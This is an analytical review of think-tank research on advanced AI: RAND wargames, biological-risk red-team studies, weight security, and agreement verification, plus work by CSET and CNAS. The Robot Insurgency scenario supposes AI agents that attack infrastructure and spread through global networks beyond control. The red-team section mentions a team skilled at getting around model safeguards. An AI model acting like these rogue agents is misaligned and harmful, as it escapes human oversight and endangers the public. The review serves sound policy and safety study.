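The game totals in RAND's published reports can't simply be added up. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each cover 26 games. Both draw on a scenario called Business and Civil Society over overlapping months, so they may share some games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios, some of which may also be counted in the other two reports.

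RAND doesn't name the players, but Smith and colleagues give a breakdown of them for the four runs of Robot Insurgency, which they held over two months starting in spring 2025.

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
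| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats. Everyone in the fourth game had government experience, while the third had one former or current staff member and 11 analysts, most of them junior. The current officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries.

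RAND first invited officials from offices that work on AI policy. It then added officials from national security agencies that AGI might affect, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It wanted nontechnical policymakers as well as AI specialists. Even so, people who come to a game about AGI probably take the subject more seriously than the average official.

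*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises of a game about biological weapons. The 119 participants, one of the larger disclosed headcounts, included senior government officials. They faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

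### Two Moonshots

The first scenario RAND reported on concerns a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the first turn, intelligence reports indicate that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

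In both turns, the players couldn't check the claims they had to act on, such as whether a 12-month timetable was realistic or whether the company had built AGI. It might have been exaggerating what a strong model could do in order to get public money. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies before one of them asked for help.

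Many of the players' proposals would speed up American AI development. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw chances to give AI companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what was holding the companies back, which matters because money won't help much if the companies are short of electricity.

Players disagreed over whether falling behind China or threats to humanity posed the greater danger. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same briefing, so better intelligence about the Chinese program might not have settled the disagreement.

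Players also disagreed about what it would mean to get AGI first. Those who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to take steps that might destabilize relations with China, and they favored a response so fast that it would bypass the government's normal procedures. In effect, the players were making their own estimates of the gap between first and second place in Abraham and colleagues' race model.

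How much time players thought they had also depended partly on how each of them defined AGI. If a company announces "AGI", one official could therefore panic while another is unconcerned, even if both believe the announcement.

### When nobody knows who attacked

In Robot Insurgency, the players first face a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, for no known reason.

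The right response depended heavily on who the attacker was. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they would have liked a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. A president would find it hard to mobilize against China and seek its help at the same time.

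Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications or isolating data centers that might be compromised. These steps resemble the preparations in the AGI Rideout strategy. In all four games, players wanted a back channel to Beijing that was in place before a rogue AI appeared.

The players were less sure how to fight the AI itself. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They also could not agree on what ordinary people should do. Some players favored a kind of civil defense in which citizens might smash dangerous machines, but others pointed out that the country might need those machines to recover.

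Players in another scenario, Cyber Surprise, leaned toward attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, China has built an AI system that rapidly repairs flaws in its software, and American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence suggests but does not prove that Beijing is responsible.

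Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it vanished. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it", although they knew little about what the system could do. Frelinger and Mueller worry about this pressure to act early.

### Trouble at home

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

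The players found that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too slow or too weak. They struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, or a computer intrusion from the start of a physical attack, in time to act. State and local officials might encounter the campaign first, without clear lines to federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. The allies had no good way to identify the attacker and respond jointly.

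The paper recommends faster attribution and information-sharing, and a clear lead agency for campaigns that cross state lines. It also recommends that the government see more of what AI developers are building and arrange partnerships with them before a crisis. Other recommendations include joint attribution with allies, export controls and more varied supply chains. The paper also recommends treating public trust in AI as a matter of national security and earning it through retraining for workers, AI education and credible safety commitments from AI companies.

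That last recommendation rests on the players' view that hostile messages worked because their targets already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. This is plausible, but the game couldn't test it, because RAND's designers decided that the campaign would inflame the public and no actual public took part. The scenario might also make officials who play it too quick to blame foreign influence. Someone who has lost a job to AI has a real complaint whether or not China repeats it. Retraining and credible safety commitments at least address that complaint.

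RAND's economic report covers 26 games, held from April 2025 to May 2026, in which similar problems arose without a foreign attack. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programs could respond. Income tax revenue would shrink just as the need for public spending rose sharply. Slower adoption might ease the disruption but cause the United States to lose ground to China, and the players found no easy way to resolve this tradeoff.

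### Tsunami and the behavior of states

In a game like Two Moonshots, the designers decide in advance what China will do, so the American players don't face a live Chinese opponent. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that instead explores how AGI might change relations between countries. In it, national leaders develop AGI and bring it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure.

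Tsunami covers both who gets AGI first and what governments do with it afterward. A leader might have the best model but hesitate to use it widely for fear of unrest at home, a choice that simple race models leave out. RAND aims only to explore the uncertainties and begin to illuminate the dynamics. The game's lessons are about how nations might behave, and it can't establish that they would behave that way.

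Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames, notes in his 2024 slides for ISODARCO, a school on disarmament and conflict, that wargame data capture strategic interaction, unlike survey data. This gives games that put countries against each other a clear advantage over asking experts for their opinions. But if Americans play the Chinese leadership, their moves may mostly reflect what Americans expect of China.

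### How much the games can prove

Games are best at finding questions that nobody thought to ask. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the wargame researcher Yuna Wong says that a good game "surfaces questions" and leads to insights the players hadn't thought of. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted a wide shutdown of robots and vehicles, then realized that they didn't know whether the government could order one, which systems it should cover or how to work with the manufacturers. These gaps are worth knowing about even if no AI ever goes rogue, because an ordinary cyberattack could raise the same problem.

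Still, there may be plans that the players didn't know about. Most of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts who may never have seen the relevant plans, so somebody would have to check with the agencies.

The premises need more caution. Smith and colleagues write that they emphasized the risk of losing control of AI, although it is unclear how that might happen. A player who thought that AI agents could never spread across the world's networks would still have spent the second turn fighting them. Players also had to assume that technology and its vulnerabilities would be much as they are today, except where the scenario changed them. This gives the attacker a remarkable new AI while leaving the defenders' capabilities roughly unchanged. Disaster therefore becomes more likely in the game, but that isn't evidence of how likely it is in reality.

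Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", so officials have to look elsewhere for some idea of how likely a threat is. With a limited budget, they need it to choose between a defense against rogue AI and, say, a larger stockpile of vaccines.

Some findings also follow partly from how the scenarios were designed. Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare all made the attacker hard to identify, so it isn't surprising that players struggled to identify the attacker and asked for better attribution. The fact that they asked for it in all three games is therefore weaker evidence that it's needed than it seems.

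Reddie lists further open questions about wargames in general: whether people behave differently in an artificial setting, how the design and the number of players affect the results, and whether elite players choose differently from others. The last question is especially relevant to RAND's games because many analysts played cabinet members. Smith and colleagues report in how many games a theme came up, but they don't compare officials' choices with analysts' choices. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four games are not exact repetitions.

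RAND's researchers acknowledge some of these limits. Their list of useful capabilities covers only what came up in the exercises, and they won't judge which policies are best until they have run a scenario many more times. They also plan runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker or have better-protected infrastructure. If RAND randomly assigned similar groups to play with or without such a capability, it could learn whether the capability changes decisions, which would be much stronger evidence than players saying they want it.

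The games also inform other research. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and existing literature to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of advanced AI. Combining these sources is sensible because researchers can check what players say against the interviews and literature. But later readers who see a finding attributed to the exercises may forget that the players had to accept the premise.

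The games may matter most for their effect on players. Officials who have spent two hours responding to a rogue AI scenario may find it easier to take the idea seriously afterward, so the games may influence officials much as a briefing does. But no published study appears to have measured whether the Day After AGI games have a lasting effect on players' views. RAND could find out by surveying players before a game, just after it and six months later, and comparing them with similar officials who hadn't played. Any change might reflect good preparation or an exaggerated fear of the scenario, so RAND would also have to ask players how likely they thought the crisis was.

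## What have these centers measured about catastrophic AI risk?

The crisis games begin after something has gone wrong, but RAND has also tried to measure whether AI models make a biological attack easier. Its first large test, published in January 2024, found no significant effect. RAND researchers expressed more concern in later papers, partly because the models had improved and partly because the researchers asked different questions.

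### The 2024 red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve red teams, each made up of three researchers playing the attacker, worked on four invented scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one randomly chosen team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "A" or "B", assigned at random. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

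Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation. They scored each plan alone, met for two days to argue over their highest and lowest scores, and then scored again. A plan's overall "viability" was the square root of its biological score times its operational score. This makes sense for an attack that fails if either half fails, because a plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5.

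| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a language model did 0.22 points worse than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about 64 percent of the time if the models made no difference. No plan was good enough for a real attacker to use.

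With only 12 teams, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence that the 2023 models did not help at all. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have left the average plan with several flaws, so the study is decent evidence that the models did not turn bad plans into workable ones.

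Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, produced two of the three worst plans even with a model's help. Another extra team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, this was probably due to careful reading of published research. Its first place is doubtful because only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

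The result also depends on the models' safeguards. Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. For model A in particular, the study partly measured how well the developer had trained it to refuse, and a version with the same knowledge but no safeguards might have been more useful.

Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had tested only planning, and so may have overstated its conclusion when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, noting that they left out the laboratory work, which would probably be harder than the planning, and did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

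### Why later papers are more worried

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that models can already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They dispute the common reassurance that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn at the bench and cannot get from a text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses while building a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task that they considered a fair stand-in for making other viruses, and all three gave accurate guidance.

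The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. Mouton and colleagues' red-team study compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, while Brent and McKelvey checked whether a model's instructions were correct. Correct instructions can still add little to what a patient person could find by searching, and a beginner can still fail to carry them out.

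Researchers can test the second possibility, and some outside RAND have done so. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) criticizes biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for covering facts and short computer tasks rather than hands-on skill. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with a language model or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. In the group with a model, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without one.

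That is roughly four people against five. Almost everyone failed, which supports the view that hands-on skill is a real barrier but also means the completion rate can't show much about whether the models helped. Newer models may do better.

RAND's own recent tests mostly measure whether an AI agent could do the skilled computer work itself, so that the user wouldn't need to learn it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven leading models with specialist biology software, which normally takes expertise to run. The agents first had to choose the right program for a job. Many scored around 80 percent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when they had to work out what kind of program a realistic scenario called for.

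The researchers then had the agents operate two programs. The agents often succeeded, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the request did not reliably help, so an expert using an agent this way would have trouble knowing in advance what to tell it.

Refusals complicated this study too. The leading closed models, whose weights are private, often refused to answer or were blocked by a content filter, especially on tasks involving viruses. Low scores on the riskier questions therefore reflect safeguards as well as ability, although even the models that answered nearly everything did worse on the scenarios. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents could lower the expertise needed to use such software, but they did not show that an agent can design a weapon. They recommend that RAND or others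 now test agents' design abilities directly.

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested agents built on eight models on tasks closer to laboratory work: designing pieces of DNA, working with a machine that makes DNA, and writing laboratory instructions. Performance varied, but every model designed biologically coherent pieces at least some of the time. Occasional success could still matter if a user can recognize the good attempts and discard the rest. A user who can't would have to check every attempt, much as the red teams had to check everything model B told them.

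### When the tests wear out

Expert panels like the one in the 2024 study are slow and expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used software to grade the models' answers instead. They found that a model can give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, but they say the grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study.

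A test also stops being informative once every model passes it. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions that still distinguish between models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In a simple version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance, and one more point of ability raises it to 73 percent. If the model's ability is already four points above the question's difficulty, one more point only raises its chance from 98 to 99 percent, a change that a tester would hardly notice.

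Many of the biology questions turned out to be of that second kind. Recent models have improved most on the remaining hard questions, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. This is a reason to give less weight to older reassuring results, including RAND's from 2024. But it is still a theory that success on those questions would help an attacker.

Forecasts of AGI are also hard to check, because they are opinions about the future and few of their dates have passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, finds that estimates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.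 But changing how the question is framed can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the same researchers put the full automation of labor at 2116.

Sarma and colleagues would rather officials watch for observable events. Officials who had planned on a slow path to AGI would need to reconsider if, for example, AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automated more than half of AI research. The report also calls for continuous testing by organizations outside the AI companies, using questions the companies haven't seen. It names RAND among the organizations already doing some of this work, so RAND could benefit if funders took the advice. An AI company has a more obvious interest in how its own model scores, however, so RAND's interest doesn't make the advice wrong.

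### Canary

RAND's main effort at outside testing is Canary, which it runs with METR on a grant from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program housed at TED. RAND's *Canary* describes the aim as finding dangerous capabilities before companies release their models. METR has experience testing what AI systems can do on their own, and RAND's biosecurity researchers study misuse. RAND runs its part from the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which also tested the agents on biology software.

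The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a goal that by 2027 any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety testing before release. It says the partners have already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't give the results. The goal could be met even if companies skip the tests or release models that do badly on them.

### Protecting the model itself

Refusals made several of RAND's tests harder to interpret, but they also hinder people with bad intentions. They work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who stole the model weights could run a copy without the company's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

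In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attacks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
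| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

A company might reach the lower levels by doing ordinary corporate security well. At the top level, though, the attacker could be a major power's intelligence service that has made the theft a priority. It could recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by such attackers without government help. A government can warn a company about foreign operations it has detected and vet staff much more thoroughly than an employer can.

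The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the scale to recommend a RAND security level for several dangerous capabilities that a model might reach. The levels give companies and officials a common way to talk about how much protection a model needs, but someone would have to try to break in to find out how much it has.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Abraham and colleagues' race model showed why restraint between the United States and China depends on catching cheaters quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, examines how governments could detect violations. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It is a plan for future measurement, and much of the equipment it calls for doesn't exist yet.

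An inspector would have to confirm both that a country's declared AI work is what the country claims and that there is no undeclared work, either inside a known data center or in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater who got past one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips record traces of what they have done | Unsolved security problems; old chips may need replacing |
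| Network taps | Devices intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place | Needs trusted computers and unsolved analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
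| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works a little like an audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country declares a data center with 10,000 AI chips, which gives it a million chip-days over 100 days. Inspectors estimate from power meters that the chips were busy 90 percent of the time, or for 900,000 chip-days, but the country has declared only one training run, which used 600,000. The inspectors would want to know how the other 300,000 chip-days were used.

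The country could try to hide the gap by claiming that the declared run had used all 900,000. So the inspectors would also repeat small parts of the run, using the declared code and data, on separate computers that both governments trust. If the results match the country's records, that part of the declaration is probably true. The inspectors would also need to know how efficiently the chips should have handled the job. Otherwise, the country could use some of the computing power for secret work and claim that the chips had run inefficiently.

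Researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, predict how much power a given job should draw, and build enclosures that reveal tampering. Governments also can't use power meters to find data centers that were never declared. They would need something like informants or intelligence work to find those.

In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe warned that inspectors would need deep access to military and commercial secrets. To address this objection, Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the model, data or code behind it. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, though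 nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punishes disclosure.

The plan covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This spares small companies and universities from inspection, but it would miss a dangerous model built with much less computing. Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed a rule, such as a limit on the computing used in training. Someone would still have to work out whether the rule made anyone safer.

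### The other federally funded centers

In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory, began assessing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with standard tasks in biological research, such as growing and separating cells. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the work is meant to advance the biosciences as well as identify risks. The two are hard to separate because a model that helps a student keep cells alive may also help someone who intends harm do the same.

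Nuclear weapons are harder for outside testers to study because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, had developed a filter to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said the filter was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests, but that figure doesn't measure how much Anthropic's model could help someone build a weapon.

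MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute, the Institute for Defense Analyses and CNA are better known for work on AI security, testing and adoption than on AGI. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute worked with OpenAI on a 2024 paper that recommended realistic tasks over factual questions for testing language models' cybersecurity skills. The Institute for Defense Analyses has published work on how to establish that an autonomous system is trustworthy, and CNA has published work on how the Navy could use AI safely.

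RAND has written about AGI more directly than any other FFRDC operator, and it paid for that work with gifts and its own income. The approval rules and staff caps for Pentagon centers probably explain part of the difference between RAND and the other operators. A sponsor about to buy an autonomous boat needs to know whether the boat will work, and its analysts can find out without taking any view on AGI.

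## What do CSET, CNAS and CSIS say about advanced AI?

CSET, CNAS and CSIS don't need a sponsor to approve their subjects, so they can write about AGI whenever they have the interest and the money. CSET treats a sudden acceleration in AI as a possibility that officials should learn to detect. CNAS has published a study of a world in which AGI exists or soon will. CSIS has spent more effort on chips and on the language models that foreign ministries might consult today. A fourth group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked the president for several simultaneous Manhattan Projects in January 2025.

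### CSET on AI that improves AI

CSET's most direct work on the future of AI is about what would happen if AI systems took over improving AI. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on the subject for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports where the participants agreed and disagreed.

Automating this research could make AI more dangerous because people would understand less of it. Machines would do more of the work, people would have less time to review it, and competition would discourage companies from slowing down to check. Outsiders would also have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. In the extreme case, a company's internal systems would improve enormously with little effect outside the company, and officials would find out only when the systems began to act in the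 world.

The early stages are already visible. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company used internal tools to make about a thousand training environments for future models. These are anecdotes, and Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down.

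Participants disagreed about what comes next because they had different views of how research works. Some expected each improvement to speed up the next, so that a productivity gain of perhaps 20 percent would grow to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Automation might instead run into diminishing returns, and the acceleration would stop. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, and then progress could be very fast while human researchers stayed essential.

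Another possibility is that a few tasks AI can't easily speed up will limit overall progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes this kind of bottleneck. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster, overall progress is about 4.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could not push it past 5. For a tenfold gain, the part that AI can't speed up must be less than a tenth of the original work, and for a thousandfold gain, less than a thousandth. On this view, the argument over an "intelligence explosion" is largely about the last few percent of the job, such as deciding which research to pursue, so evidence that AI has mastered the first 80 percent doesn't settle it.

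Either camp can also explain away evidence that seems to contradict its view. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models have trouble using a mouse and keyboard, while someone who expects fast progress might blame the software connecting the model to the computer. If the share of automated tasks keeps growing, the skeptic can reply that those tasks are the ones that are easy to describe and grade. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect an explosion in advance or rule one out.

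Even a fully automated AI laboratory might not change the rest of the world at once. An AI that excels at AI research might need a lot of new data before it could do useful materials science, and it might have to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. This delay would give governments time to respond, but it might be short if the system could learn a new field from very little data or practice in simulation.

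CSET wants officials to have better indicators of how far AI companies have automated their own research. Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the lower two but none for the upper two, which AI would have to master before a company could do without its researchers. They therefore suggest tracking how companies divide spending between staff and computing, whether they lay off junior engineers, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Companies disclose such information when it suits them, and the early transparency laws don't focus on it, so CSET looks for ways to make more of it visible.

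This is a modest request, and it makes sense under any of the forecasts. It rests on the claim that explosive progress is possible and warrants preparation now. Participants at the workshop broadly agreed with that claim, but they had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject, and they differed widely on how likely such progress is.

### CSET's data on chips, talent and China

Most of CSET's work has little to do with AGI. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes seven research teams, several of which specialize in turning scattered documents into data. One team examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defense contract awards and found newer commercial vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. Contracts are better evidence of the Chinese military's intentions than speeches, but they can't show whether the equipment works, and the most secret purchases may never appear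 in public records.

CSET's Supply Chain Explorer tracks where China has learned to make its own chips and chipmaking equipment and where the United States still leads. For 2026, CSET planned to publish technical details of more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors. CSET's *CyberAI* describes work by three of the center's researchers on how far verifying a chip's location could help enforce export controls. Another tool, PATHWISE, maps where cyber and AI workers train and where employers want them. CSET also maintains AGORA, a searchable collection of AI laws, regulations and standards for people who write rules.

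One team, Peer Watch, does treat AGI as a pressing policy problem. It studies how China acquires foreign technology, and it reports that China is pursuing AGI aggressively and by many routes, while American companies concentrate on generative AI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET complain that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made Westerners take Chinese AI seriously but also left them thinking that large statistical models were China's only path to AGI.

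One alternative is "embodied AI", or AI in physical agents such as robots and drones. Hannas, Chang and two colleagues described it as a Chinese path to AGI in a December 2025 report in CSET's *Compete*. If they are right, American officials who follow only China's language models could miss the approach that works. But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to build robots, so a boom in robotics is weak evidence of a push for AGI.

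Andrew Lohn, also at CSET, argues in a September 2026 report that winning an AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. He says a country also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how building and using AI leads to an advantage and then to something it wants, such as profit or success in war. Jackson made a related argument at RAND when he subtracted the harm from accidents.

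Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who is now CSET's interim executive director, has her own reason for not organizing policy around the arrival of AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she discusses why AI progress might stay "jagged", with systems excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A jagged system might design chips brilliantly but be unable to run an office, and nobody could name the day it became AGI. A rule that waited for AGI might therefore never take effect, whereas one that applied once a model could design chips would still work.

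### CNAS imagines that AGI has arrived

CNAS has gone further than CSET in asking officials to plan for AGI itself. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when AGI will come. It uses what it calls "informed speculation" to examine how the rivalry between the United States and China would change.

Its main argument is that a country with AGI would still have to turn the technology into power. The study lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects that follow from the other four. Any of these might help the leading country less than expected, or even leave it worse off. An AGI that can do an engineer's job adds little to growth if running it costs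 more than employing the engineer, and a country that lost control of its AGI could end up weaker than its rival.

CNAS divides the choices facing officials into four periods: when the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both do. It recommends that officials rehearse deciding whether and when to act against a Chinese AGI program, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. It also recommends talking to China about AGI through diplomatic channels. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will conflict, and it wants officials to manage the tension because neither unlimited competition nor full cooperation is realistic.

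The phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can see AGI emerging. A plan to intervene when China is about to reach AGI is of little use if American intelligence can't tell that it is about to, and the players in RAND's Two Moonshots game had that difficulty. CNAS therefore wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for frontier models. That should help, although better algorithms are harder to detect than new data centers.

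### Risk as a condition of progress

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own endangers the United States whether or not an American system is better. He says that basing policy on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He assesses systems from seven Chinese developers and finds that some can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. The Chinese government can use such systems directly. They also spread abroad because they are cheap and anyone can download them, and foreign companies may come to depend on them.

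Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published three such assessments, each weeks or months after the system's release. Three days would be enough to run automated benchmarks but not a study like RAND's biological test, in which the red teams alone took seven weeks.

Remler also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That ratio could mean 1.2 percent of the time against 0.1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. An official who took his advice to look at absolute risk would need the underlying rates.

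While Remler concentrates on Chinese systems, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) examine how ready the US government is for dangers from any advanced AI in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. They argue that the handful of companies that understand the technology best lack the security expertise and commercial incentive to manage risks to the nation. The government is responsible for managing those risks but is still acquiring the expertise it needs.

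They want the government to get better at anticipating risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the lead agency for AI risks, fund it for that role, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They also want the White House science office to draft a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. A backup plan is easier to accept than a new mandate, but someone would have to decide that the voluntary arrangements had failed, and the companies would hold much of the evidence for that decision.

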